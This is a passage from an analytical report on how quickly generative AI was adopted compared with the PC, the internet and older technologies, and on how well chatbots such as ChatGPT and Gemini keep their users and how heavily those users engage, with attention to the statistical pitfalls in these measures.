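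ChatGPT's first users needed no new equipment, whereas the first PC users needed an expensive machine and the first internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. Deming made this point in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, calling the older technologies "base layers" that made AI easy to adopt.

The difference between work and home supports this explanation. Employers paid for work PCs, so price was no obstacle to workers, and early adoption at work was similar for the PC and AI. At home, where people had to buy their own PCs, early adoption was nearly seven times as high for AI as for the PC. Bick and colleagues accept that low cost probably explains much of AI's fast spread outside work.

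Bick and colleagues' finding about the speed of adoption still holds, but it is weak evidence of value. Somebody who expects a chatbot to be worth a few cents a day may well use a free one, but would not spend weeks of wages on a computer without expecting much more from it. Two technologies can therefore have equal adoption rates but very different benefits, as Bick and colleagues also acknowledge. If AI does turn out to be useful, though, its low cost means that its effects could reach most people sooner than the PC's did.

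Another objection is that the survey may count people who barely use AI, since someone who tried ChatGPT twice might answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI?" In the 2024 waves, 40% said they used it, and 32% had used it in the previous week. The lower figure is still ahead of the 20% for the PC and the internet, whose questions did not require recent use either. Only 9% used AI daily, and the older surveys have no comparable figure. Someone who had paid for a home computer in 1984 probably used it regularly, so a yes may have indicated more regular use for the PC than it does for a free chatbot.

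### Korea and Europe

Korea seems to have adopted generative AI even faster than the United States. Suh and Oh (2026, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Of these workers, 63.5% had used generative AI at some point, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Suh and Oh describe Korean adoption as about twice the American rate and its early spread as much faster than the internet's.

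The twofold gap between Korea and the United States is probably an overestimate. Suh and Oh compared their mid-2025 survey with earlier figures from Bick and colleagues, and they asked whether workers had ever used AI for their job, a looser test than current use. According to Allen, weekly use at work in the United States was about 26% in November 2024 and 35% a year later. This suggests a rate of around 31% in mid-2025, which makes the Korean rate about 1.2 times the American one. The comparison with the internet may also favour AI, because workers tend to take up new tools at a higher rate than the whole population, which includes retired people.

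Adoption in the European Union is lower. A 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. The survey includes older people whom the American one leaves out, but the gap is wide. Rates also differ greatly between countries, with 46.6% in Estonia and 17.8% in Romania.

*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) compares the two technologies at similar levels of adoption, so it doesn't need start dates. For each country, Watanabe took the 2025 adoption rate for generative AI and found the year when overall internet use was closest to it, accepting only matches within five percentage points. The paper then compares the gap in use between people with high and low levels of education. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in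 2025, including 50.6% of those with a high level of education and 20.2% of those with a low one. Internet use was at a similar overall level, 36.6%, in 2003, when the rates for the two groups were 71.2% and 14.9%. The education gap was 56 points for the internet and 30 for AI.

Sixteen of 35 countries had a match. In 15 of them, the percentage-point gap between the groups' adoption rates was smaller for AI, and the median gap was 28.6 points for AI against 56.4 for the internet. Part of the difference arises because a larger share of Europeans now have a high level of education. When Watanabe used matching methods that accounted for this, only seven or eight countries qualified, and the typical difference between the two gaps shrank from about 28 points to 10 or 11. The ratio between the two rates is a less reliable measure. It was smaller for AI in 13 of the 16 countries, but the result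 was no longer statistically significant after Watanabe removed the countries matched to the first year of their internet data.

The internet arrived late in the 16 countries, so they are not typical of Europe. Watanabe could not find a matching year for Germany, France, Sweden and nine other EU countries because their internet use was already more than five points above the 2025 rate of AI use when the usable data began. He works at Glasp, whose products include AI summaries of web pages and videos. He says readers cannot verify that he planned the analysis before seeing the results.

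In these countries, the internet reached AI's 2025 level of adoption between 2003 and 2010, with a median of 2005, a decade after the American start date. Generative AI took about three years. By this rough measure, AI's lead over the internet appears larger there than in the United States, although that is partly because the internet came late to these countries.

Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of US workers with a university degree used AI at work in 2024, twice the share among other workers, and that the education gap in computer use was very similar in 1984. But AI use was 7.5 percentage points higher among men, whereas computer use had been six points higher among women, many of whom worked as secretaries.

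### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, because few people know of the technology or have learned how to use it. Growth is fastest in the middle, when there are many users to learn from and many people still to persuade. It then slows as the remaining non-users become fewer and harder to win over. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

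p(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, m is the date when it reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how quickly it approaches the ceiling. Adoption grows by about b × p × (1 − p ÷ K) a year. With a ceiling of 90% and b at 0.4, it grows by about 3 percentage points a year when adoption is at 9%, 9 points at 45%, and 3 points at 81%.

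The economist Zvi Griliches used this S-shaped curve in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of how American farmers adopted hybrid seed. He described each region by three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. Comparing technologies only at two years after launch does not separate the start of adoption from its speed, and it does not show where adoption will level off.

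Generative AI reached each level of American adoption three to four years sooner after its start than the internet did, but it gained almost all of that lead in its first two years. Adoption reached 44.6% in August 2024, 54.6% in August 2025 and 60.8% in August 2026, when generative AI was roughly 1.75, 2.75 and 3.75 years old. The internet reached the same levels about 5.5, 6.5 and 7 years after April 1995. Since its first two years, generative AI has grown no faster than the internet did at the same levels. This pattern is likely for a free product that runs on existing devices, because low cost makes the most difference at the start.

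The ceiling is much harder to estimate. The logistic curve that passes exactly through the three August figures levels off at 67%. If the last figure had been two points higher, the curve would level off at 79%, and if it had been two points lower, at 61%. An error of two points is quite possible in a survey of this size, so forecasts of generative AI's eventual reach based on these data would mostly reflect noise.

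Evidence on how workers use AI suggests some room for growth. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only one in six. Workers who use AI for one task also tend to use it for others, which fits the idea that people make the effort to learn it once and then find further uses. If so, use within occupations should deepen as workers gain experience, though some of that deepening will come from existing users and won't raise the adoption rate.

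### Older technologies

Longer records show that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, with exceptions. The table uses US government statistics for the telephone, electricity and radio, Nielsen's estimates for television, and a Pew Research Center survey for the smartphone. The rows are only roughly comparable, because a household with one radio counts as an adopter even if only one person listens to it.

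| Technology | Clock starts | Adoption in the United States | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | first commercial exchange, 1878 | 35% of households in 1920 | 42 |
| Electricity | Edison's first New York power station, 1882 | 35% of households in 1920 | 38 |
| Radio | regular broadcasting, 1920 | 40% of households in 1930 | 10 |
| Television | commercial broadcasting, 1941 | 34% of households in 1952 | 11 |
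| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | about 40% of adults in 1993 | 12 |
| Internet | commercial traffic, 1995 | about 40% of people in 2000 | 5 |
| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | 35% of adults in 2011 | 4 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% of adults aged 18 to 64 in late 2024 | 2 |

The telephone and electricity could reach a home only after companies ran wires to it. Radio needed no such network and spread about four times faster. Television's measured adoption time includes the Second World War, when American factories stopped making sets. After production resumed, television spread from 9% of households in 1950 to 87% in 1960. The PC took longer to spread than radio had 60 years earlier, so later technologies do not always spread faster.

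Adoption can also fall. The share of American households with a telephone fell from about 41% in 1930 to 31% in 1933 because many families could no longer afford one during the Depression. Free chatbots face less of this risk, but a recession could reduce paid subscriptions in the same way.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the delay between rich and poor countries had shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they used each technology had grown. A chatbot that is available almost everywhere on its first day removes much of the delay, but could still leave a wide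 gap in how intensively countries use it.

Popular charts of "years to 50 million users" are a poor guide to these differences. One widely repeated version gives radio 38 years, television 13 and the internet 4. But according to the US census, about 12 million families had a radio in 1930, ten years after regular broadcasting began. At roughly four people per family, that is close to 50 million listeners. The 38-year figure is possible only if the count starts in the 1890s, with the first wireless telegraphy experiments, or measures something other than listeners. Gisle Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003) examined such claims and found that the internet had spread through the United States about as fast as radio and television.

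The 50 million threshold was also about 40% of the American population in 1930 but is only about 15% now. For a product with a worldwide audience, it is about 0.6% of the world's population.

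## How many users stay

Retention curves show how long people keep using generative AI, which user totals and adoption rates don't. Chatbot companies rarely publish these curves. Most of the public ones come from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and often bases its curves on outside estimates of web traffic.

### The stages of a retention curve

Rodriguez and Immerman divided the typical revenue retention curve into three stages, using figures from dozens of leading AI companies. In the first three months, the curve drops steeply as customers who were only curious leave. It then flattens, because most of the remaining customers have found a lasting use for the product. After about nine months it may rise, as those customers spend more or former ones return. The sample consists of successful companies, so it leaves out failed products whose curves never flattened.

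The size of the early drop depends partly on what a company charges. Rodriguez and Immerman argue that most people will pay $20 to try something for a month, so a cheap product with many possible uses attracts customers who soon leave. A generous free version lets people experiment first, and those who then pay are more likely to stay. People who were only curious still leave, but they count toward the free product's retention instead of the paid product's, so two equally useful products can have very different paid retention.

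A user retention curve rises only when more people return than leave. If 400 of a cohort's 1,000 members are active in month six, and then 30 stop and 50 lapsed members come back, 420 are active in month seven. In *Why retention is so hard for new tech products*, Chen describes such rises as very rare. Revenue curves rise more often, because customers who stay tend to spend more over time.

### ChatGPT's smiling curve

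Rodriguez and Immerman give ChatGPT as the best example of a smiling curve, in which retention falls and then rises. They attribute such rises to improvements that bring former users back. Their ChatGPT curve is based on monthly visits to the website, and they suspect that including the app would make the smile more pronounced. It could also make the smile less pronounced, because someone who moved from the website to the app and later used the website again would appear in the website data as a returning user, even if they had never stopped using ChatGPT.

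Weekly retention follows a similar pattern. In early 2026 *Charts of the Week*, an Andreessen Horowitz newsletter, reported that ChatGPT's average retention rose from the second week onwards, with a further upturn at week 23. Gemini's retention fell at first and began to rise in week 10.

Average retention over several cohorts can rise even if no lapsed users return. For example, suppose one cohort started 30 weeks ago and its retention holds steady at 50%, while another of the same size started 20 weeks ago and holds steady at 30%. Their average is 40% up to week 20. From week 21 only the older cohort has data, so the average jumps to 50%. Tracking each cohort separately avoids the problem.

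Card payments provide some evidence that ChatGPT's smile-shaped retention curve is real. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* describes an upward bend among paying customers too. It also cites research by Dan McCarthy, a business professor, who found that newer cohorts stay at higher rates than older ones. Only the older cohorts have reached the end of an average curve, so this difference would pull the end down and would not explain the upward bend. New features may have brought people back. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's image generator, released in March 2025, added a million users an hour at its peak, and it probably drew back some lapsed users as well.

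Moore and Moore, also of Andreessen Horowitz, reported in December 2025 that ChatGPT kept 50% of its desktop users after 12 months and Gemini kept 25%. The gap was smaller among paying users, with ChatGPT keeping 68% and Gemini 57%. The figures come from the data firm YipitData. According to *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, YipitData's panel covers several million desktop users worldwide and collects their web requests through services such as browser extensions and VPNs. The panel therefore misses use in phone apps.

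A month-12 retention figure covers only people who joined at least a year earlier. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 550 million between November 2024 and February 2026, and its 50% figure covers few of these newer users. Gemini's figure covers users who joined before Google's 2025 release of image and video tools, which brought much of Gemini's growth.

BOND reports a different measure, the share of one week's ChatGPT users who came back the following week. It rose from 58% in January 2023 to 80% in April 2025. Most of the remaining 20% must have come back later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so if they had all left for good, replacing them would have taken 100 million new users a week, or about five billion a year.

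The rise from 58% to 80% may also overstate how much people's habits changed. In January 2023 ChatGPT's user base was roughly doubling each month, so a large share of any week's users were new, and new users are the most likely to leave. Even if the share returning the next week stayed at 40% for new users and 85% for established users, the overall rate would rise from 62.5% to 80.5% as new users fell from half of all users to a tenth.

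### Counting from month three

Rodriguez and Immerman propose dividing month-12 retention by month-3 retention, so that a company's result doesn't depend on how many curious people signed up. The table applies this to three imaginary products, each with a cohort of 1,000.

| Product | Active in month 3 | Active in month 12 | Month-12 retention | Month 12 ÷ month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 560 | 56% | 70% |
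| B | 400 | 360 | 36% | 90% |
| C | 50 | 45 | 4.5% | 90% |

Product A kept the most users after a year but has the lowest ratio. Products B and C have the same ratio, although B kept eight times as many users. The ratio excludes everyone who left in the first three months, 600 users for B and 950 for C.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring early losses. A popular video might have brought product C 900 visitors who never had a use for it, and a company shouldn't look worse because more people heard of it. But the ratio is a poor guide to whether a typical person who tries the product finds it useful. Rodriguez and Immerman's separate cost measure includes the early losses. If attracting each sign-up costs $10, a customer retained at month three costs $12.50 for A, $25 for B and $200 for C.

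Rodriguez and Immerman chose month three as a rule of thumb because most of the curves they studied begin to flatten around then. They treat a steep fall after that as a warning sign. If a product's novelty takes six months to wear off, the month-three count used in the ratio would still include many users who are only curious.

A retention ratio that compares month-12 revenue with month-three revenue can exceed 100% even as customers leave. Suppose 400 customers each pay $20 in month three, or $8,000 in total. By month 12, 100 have left, 260 still pay $20 and 40 have moved to a $100 plan. Revenue is now $9,200, or 115% of the month-three total, although a quarter of the customers have left. Free users bring in no subscription revenue, so for them the ratio has to count people, and it can exceed 100% only if former users return.

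### Developers who switch models

Software developers can switch AI models much more easily than most people can switch chatbots. OpenRouter, for example, gives its customers access to more than 300 models through a single account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter's users by the model they used and the month they started using it, then tracked how many were active in later months. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz.

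Most cohorts shrank quickly, except for a few that the researchers call "foundational cohorts", who started using a model around the time of its release. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) gives a slightly lower figure for Gemini, almost 35%. People who started using the same models that autumn left much faster. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting cohort.

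Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by supposing that developers have difficult tasks that no existing model can do. When a new model can do one, those developers build their software around it and have little reason to change. Users who come later find several models good enough, so they keep switching.

Another explanation is that the first people to try a new model differ from those who come later. Heavy users of OpenRouter probably test each major release within days, and they would stay active longer than casual users whichever model they chose. Google had offered preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, so the June cohort probably included developers who already relied on it. The data cannot separate these effects from a good match between model and task. They also end in November 2025, only five months after the Gemini cohort began.

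Not everyone finds a 40% rate impressive. In *Some charts that caught my attention*, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives called the curves for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discouraging for AI optimists.

Unusually, activity fell and then rose again in some cohorts using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The rise came about three months after joining for people who started using its R1 model in April 2025, and about two months after joining for a July cohort of another model. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users tried alternatives and came back because DeepSeek suited their work or cost less. This is a guess, because they had no access to the text of any request.

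Retention curves for individual models understate how many developers keep using AI. A developer who uses AI every day but moves to a better model every three months counts as a lost user four times a year. Such moves are probably common, because the best model holds its lead for an average of only 41 days, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. A developer who stops using OpenRouter and buys access directly from Anthropic also counts as lost.

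Developers' retention can also overstate their interest, because software written to call a particular model can keep calling it without anyone deciding each month to continue. These curves are therefore a poor guide to the retention of ordinary chatbot users, who have to open the product themselves every time.

### Trying ChatGPT and continuing to use it

Home browsing records can show both how many people have tried ChatGPT and how much they use it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from Comscore, which offers American households incentives to install software that records browsing on their home computers. The paper counts a household as an adopter if it has ever visited ChatGPT. The share of adopters rose from 9.3% at the end of 2023 to 16.3% a year later, but it could not have fallen, because households that stopped using ChatGPT still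 count.

Over the same year, ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. If adopters browse about as much as other households, its share of their browsing time rose from roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. That share would probably have fallen if most new adopters had tried ChatGPT once and left. But it doesn't show how many households stopped using ChatGPT, since a minority of heavy users could raise the average even if most had quit.

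Blank and colleagues chose the "ever used" test because their data do not cover phones. A household that moved to the ChatGPT app would otherwise look as if it had quit. The time figures probably understate continued use for the same reason.

The study also provides some evidence about why people stay. The economists scored each household by the share of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites for tasks a chatbot could do or help with, such as looking up information. By the end of 2024, 20% of households in the top third had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12% in the bottom third. ChatGPT took up 0.59% of the top third's browsing time and 0.27% of the bottom third's. Dividing these shares by the adoption rates gives about 3.0% for adopters in the top third and 2.3% for those in the bottom third, so households with more use for a chatbot were more likely to try it and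 used it more once they had.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates who used ChatGPT to write code kept using it for longer. Their hazard ratio, which compares the risk of stopping at any given time, was 0.02, and a ratio below one means a lower risk. More surprisingly, the ratio was 0.01 for students who received unintended or inconsistent answers, one of whom persisted through 141 turns of errors. The researchers conclude that such breakdowns can deepen a student's involvement, but the cause may run the other way, because a student who keeps using ChatGPT has more chances to encounter an error.

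Random assignment removes the effect of who chooses to start using a product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks and others to play word games. Four weeks after the assignment ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued at all, compared with 40 of the 65 in the games group. Only six people (9%) were still using the chatbot, while 26 (40%) were still playing the games. Three weeks of daily chatbot use did not create a lasting habit in most participants, but they had not sought out a companion, so the result is weak evidence about people who do.

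### Using more than one assistant

Most people use a single assistant, but the share who use several has grown. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major chatbot, according to Moore and Moore. By January 2026, about 20% of its weekly web users also used Gemini in the same week, according to YipitData figures in Moore's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2026). Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* similarly concluded from a poll of American adults that people increasingly use different assistants.

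Paying for two assistants is less common. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025, of whom 5.6% were also paying for Claude. After six months, ChatGPT had kept 72.5% of those who paid for both and 80.4% of the rest. 赵, summarising Moore's October 2026 edition in *AI付费市场，已出现不需要登上大众流量榜的生意*, reports that 13% of people who pay for one AI product also pay for another.

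Retention is harder to interpret when people use several assistants. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once every two months counts as a retained ChatGPT user but often as an inactive Gemini user. Gemini's lower desktop retention may partly reflect people like this, who still use AI but have Gemini as a second choice.

### Comparison with earlier products

The table sets ChatGPT's figure beside those for other products. The measures differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

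| Product | Share who stayed | Measured after | Who counts as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 50% | 12 months | active desktop users |
| Facebook and Instagram | about 80% | 5 months | not stated |
| Typical mobile game | a few percent | 5 months | not stated |
| Established consumer apps, 2023 | 63% (median) | 1 month | app users |
| Generative AI apps, 2023 | 42% (median) | 1 month | app users |
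| Leading consumer apps, 2025 | more than 30% | 30 days | app users |
| OpenAI's Sora app, 2025 | under 8% | 30 days | app users |
| Average Android app | about 10% | 30 days | daily users |
| Threads, 2023 | under 50% | 3 weeks | people who had signed up |
| Internet in the United States, 2003 | about 89% | any time since first use | people still online |

The figures for social networks and mobile games come from Tunguz, who places AI models between the two, at under 10% to about 40%. The comparison is weak because he gives no source for the social networks or the games, and his range for AI comes from the OpenRouter study, which tracks individual models. A fairer comparison with Facebook would use ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT's 50% retention after 12 months is lower than Facebook's 80% after five months, but ChatGPT's figure leaves out phones and covers a longer period.

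*Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital found a median one-month retention of 42% for early generative AI apps, compared with 63% for established apps in entertainment, social media, games and education. However, the established apps were well-known successes that had already outlived many weaker competitors.

OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT and spent 20 days at the top of the American App Store, according to Moore. But Moore and Moore quote Sensor Tower estimates that fewer than 8% of its users were still active at day 30, compared with more than 30% for leading consumer apps on the same measure. Sora failed as a social network, but Moore later reported that it still had about three million daily users, some of them video makers who used it as a tool and published their work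 elsewhere.

The 30% for leading apps and the 63% for established ones may describe similar behaviour. Someone who opens an app on two random days a week has a two-in-seven chance of using it on day 30 but will almost certainly use it at some point that month. Chen similarly notes that the average Android app loses about 90% of its daily users within 30 days. Many of them still open it every week or month, so more than a tenth of people keep using the app.

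Threads lost users even faster than most AI products. About three weeks after its launch, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that fewer than half of the people who had signed up were still using it. Because Instagram users could join easily, sign-ups are a larger and less committed starting group than people who had used the product for a week. Threads grew despite the steep early drop and had more than 400 million monthly users two years later.

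The early internet is the closest comparison for generative AI as a technology, because its retention didn't depend on one product. A 2003 survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that 42% of American adults did not use the internet and that 17% of them had used it before. About 7% of adults were therefore former users and 58% were current users, so roughly one in nine people who had ever been online had stopped. Some of them probably stopped because they no longer had a computer or couldn't afford the subscription.

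No survey of generative AI matches Pew's test exactly. In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, 59% of workers who had ever tried generative AI had used it in the previous week. The other 41% include people who use it every few weeks and people who have stopped using it. The share still using it is therefore at least 59% and could be as high as the internet's 89%.

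## How often and how deeply people use the products

Someone who opens a chatbot once a month and someone who uses it every day can look the same on a retention curve. The ratio of daily to monthly active users gives a rough idea of which is more common. Moore and Moore cite YipitData estimates from late 2025 that put the ratio at 36% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini.

### Days of use per month

Multiplying the ratio by 30 gives the average number of days a month that a monthly user was active. If 100 people use a product during a month and 36 of them are active on a typical day, that makes 1,080 days of use, or about 11 each. In the table, the Grok and Meta AI ratios come from Sensor Tower estimates that Moore and Moore also quote, and the first two rows use totals that Meta published.

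| Product | Date | Daily-to-monthly ratio | Average days of use in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of Meta's four main apps | December 2023 | 80% | 24 |
| Facebook | December 2023 | 69% | 21 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 | 36% | 11 |
| Grok app | December 2025 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Gemini | December 2025 | 21% | 6 |
| Meta AI app | December 2025 | 16% | 5 |

The Facebook figure is old because Meta stopped reporting Facebook's users separately after 2023, according to Statista. The 80% figure covers Meta's apps together, so a person who uses WhatsApp on weekdays and Instagram at weekends counts as active every day. The ratio for a single app could be well below 80%.

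Other sources imply a higher ratio of daily to monthly users for ChatGPT. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), a report by the consultancy Charles River Associates, puts its daily users at more than 390 million in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of 810 million monthly users at about that time, which gives a ratio of 48%. But Moore and Moore estimate that ChatGPT already had 800 to 900 million weekly users, so its monthly total was probably above 810 million. If it had a billion monthly users, the ratio would be 39%, close to YipitData's figure.

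New users lower the ratio of daily to monthly users, because someone who tries a product once counts in the monthly total but on only one day. Gemini's desktop users grew 155% in a year, compared with 23% for ChatGPT, so a larger share of Gemini's users were probably only trying it out. That may explain part of the gap between the two products' ratios.

In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asked why, if generative AI was such an important change in computing, most people who knew how to use it found it useful only once a week. He thinks daily use is the right test, because someone who opened WhatsApp or Instagram only once a month had not really found a use for it. One reply is that a messaging app has new messages every day, whereas people open a chatbot only when a question or task comes up. But this is a weaker defense of a product that its makers present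 as useful for almost any kind of work, since most people have some work to do every day.

The ratio also doesn't show how use is spread among people. A ratio of 36% could mean that everybody uses ChatGPT on 11 days a month, or that 30% use it every day and the other 70% on two or three days. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's survey helps to separate these cases. It found that nearly 90% of American users are active weekly and about a quarter daily. If the other weekly users came on one day a week, about 34% of all users would be active on a typical day. If they came on three days, it would be 53%.

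The 36% for ChatGPT is close to the lower figure, so many of its weekly users may use it only once or twice a week. But the survey covers all AI products together, so someone who uses ChatGPT on Mondays and Claude on Thursdays is active twice a week in the survey and once a week in ChatGPT's count.

A small group of people use AI apps very often. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from Apptopia, which sells estimates of app use, groups people in the United States by how often they use AI apps. Between December 2025 and April 2026, high-frequency users grew from 6.8% to 8.5% of everyone tracked, including people who had never used AI. Active users of any kind grew from 32.1% to 35% of the same population, so the high-frequency share of active users rose from about 21% to 24%.

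### Messages per user

Chatterji and colleagues measured how heavily people use ChatGPT from its records of the number of messages each account on a free or individual paid plan sent each day. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. A message can be anything from "thanks" to a request for a long report, so the count is only a rough guide to how much people get done.

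The study grouped accounts by sign-up quarter and divided each cohort's daily messages by its weekly active users. It smoothed the results with a 90-day average and started each cohort's line 90 days after the last member joined, which removes much of the early use driven by curiosity. Messages per active user were roughly flat through 2024, then rose in all cohorts together. In July 2025, the earliest users who were still active sent about 40% more messages than two years before.

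Average messages per user rose because usage increased within cohorts, not because keener people were joining. People who joined earlier consistently sent more messages than those who joined later, so new users held the overall average down.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise to better models and to users slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do. The timing is stronger evidence for better models. If people needed a year to learn what ChatGPT was good for, those who joined in early 2023 would have started sending more messages in early 2024, and those who joined in early 2024 would have done so a year later. Messages rose in all the cohorts at about the same time, so the cause was probably something that reached everyone at once. A new model would do that, but so would a wave of news stories about things to try.

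Most of the growth in ChatGPT use between June 2024 and June 2025 was not for work. Daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, while weekly users roughly quadrupled. Estimates from a sample of messages classified by a language model show that non-work messages grew eightfold and work messages 3.4-fold. The average user therefore sent about twice as many non-work messages as a year earlier and about a sixth fewer work messages.

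New users with different interests account for only a minority of the shift toward non-work use. Deming, a co-author of the study, says in his newsletter, forklightning, that more than two thirds of the growth occurred within cohorts of users who joined around the same time. Work messages per user may have fallen partly because people moved some work to other tools. The data exclude accounts that employers buy, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding products outside ChatGPT.

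### What new users do after six months

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a more recent group of users sent 50% more messages six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data come from a random 0.1% of individual-plan accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. Only accounts created before December were six months old by then, so the six-month result comes from about the first six or seven weeks of sign-ups.

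OpenAI measured what it calls depth by comparing the number of messages a user sent in their latest 28 days with the number they sent in the 28 days after creating their account. To measure breadth, or the number of tasks, it used a language model to sort messages into 53 categories and counted how many of them a user had ever tried. OpenAI left out banned users, people under 18, and anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days.

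Breadth on this definition can never fall. Someone who tries three kinds of task in the first month and three others later has doubled their breadth, even if they now use ChatGPT for only one. The figure measures how much people have explored and is a poor guide to how many uses they keep.

The depth figure depends on how OpenAI counts people who stop using the product, which it doesn't specify. If half of the users have stopped after six months and OpenAI counts them as sending zero messages, a 50% rise in the average means the other half send three times the original average. If OpenAI leaves them out, the rise could come entirely from their departure. For example, if the people who later left had sent 50 messages in their first month and those who stayed had sent 150, the average would go from 100 to 150 without anyone changing their habits.

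Comparing each remaining user with their own first month would avoid this problem. However, the users who remain at six months would still over-represent people whose use grew, because people whose use is shrinking are more likely to stop altogether.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers messages up to September 2026, could also miss some growth because it excludes company accounts and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably under-represents business and technical use. Someone who moves their programming from ChatGPT to Codex, for example, appears in the data to use OpenAI's products less.

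### Time spent in the apps

Time spent is sometimes a better measure of use than the number of messages, because a person may spend an hour on one long answer. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, or seven minutes a day. Claude users spend about 120 minutes a month and Gemini users about 100.

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. People also spent about 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the projected quarterly average for apps, so counting only apps misses at least half of the total time. Time on the websites rose 41% in a year and visits rose 28%, so the average visit became about 10% longer.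 Some of the website time may come from browser tabs that people left open.

Apptopia's January brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), found that time per ChatGPT user fell 6.4% between June and December 2025, while time per Claude user rose 283%. The whole market grew 81% over those six months, and new users tend to be lighter ones, so ChatGPT's average may have fallen even if its established users spent as much time as before.

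Claude's gains also slowed. The top tenth of its users by time spent averaged about as much time in August 2026 as in January, down from a peak in March, according to Apptopia's September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

### How averages rise when light users leave

Average use per active user rises when light users leave, even if everyone else uses the product as much as before. In this example, half the light users stop after the first month.

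| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, each sending 50 messages a week | 20 | 20 |
| Light users, each sending 5 messages a week | 80 | 40 |
| Total messages a week | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Average per active user | 14 | 20 |

Average use per user rises by 43% while total use falls by 14%. A company that lost 40% of its users in a month could therefore report higher engagement if it published only the average.

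Apptopia's May brief found that half of low-frequency users of American AI apps dropped out in any given month, while almost no high-frequency users did. About a quarter of the dropouts came back each month, mostly as light users, which brings average use per user back down.

If a share d of users leaves and the rest spend the same amount of time in the product as before, average time per user can rise by at most d ÷ (1 − d). It rises that much only if the people who left had spent no time in the product. In August 2026, daily users of American chatbot apps fell 3.9%, according to Apptopia, so departures could have raised the average by up to 4.1%. Time per user rose 6.8%, excluding Grok. If the two figures cover roughly the same users, at least some of the people who stayed were spending more time in the apps.

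The measures described so far are not equally exposed to this error.

| Measure | Can it rise just because light users leave? |
|---|---|
| Daily-to-monthly ratio | Yes |
| Time per user (Apptopia, Sensor Tower) | Yes |
| Messages per weekly active user, by cohort (Chatterji and colleagues) | Yes |
| Total messages from one cohort (Chatterji and colleagues) | No |
| Messages six months after sign-up (OpenAI) | Yes, unless OpenAI counts people who stop as zero |
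| Kinds of task ever tried (OpenAI) | Yes, under the same condition |

The best check on Chatterji and colleagues' 40% figure is the total number of messages each cohort sends. The first cohort's total fell somewhat during 2023, started to grow again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025. Nobody can join a past cohort, and people who leave can only reduce its total, so some members must have been sending more messages. They may include former users who returned as well as people who never stopped. The growth is therefore real, but part of the 40% may still come from light users leaving.

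### Following the same people over time

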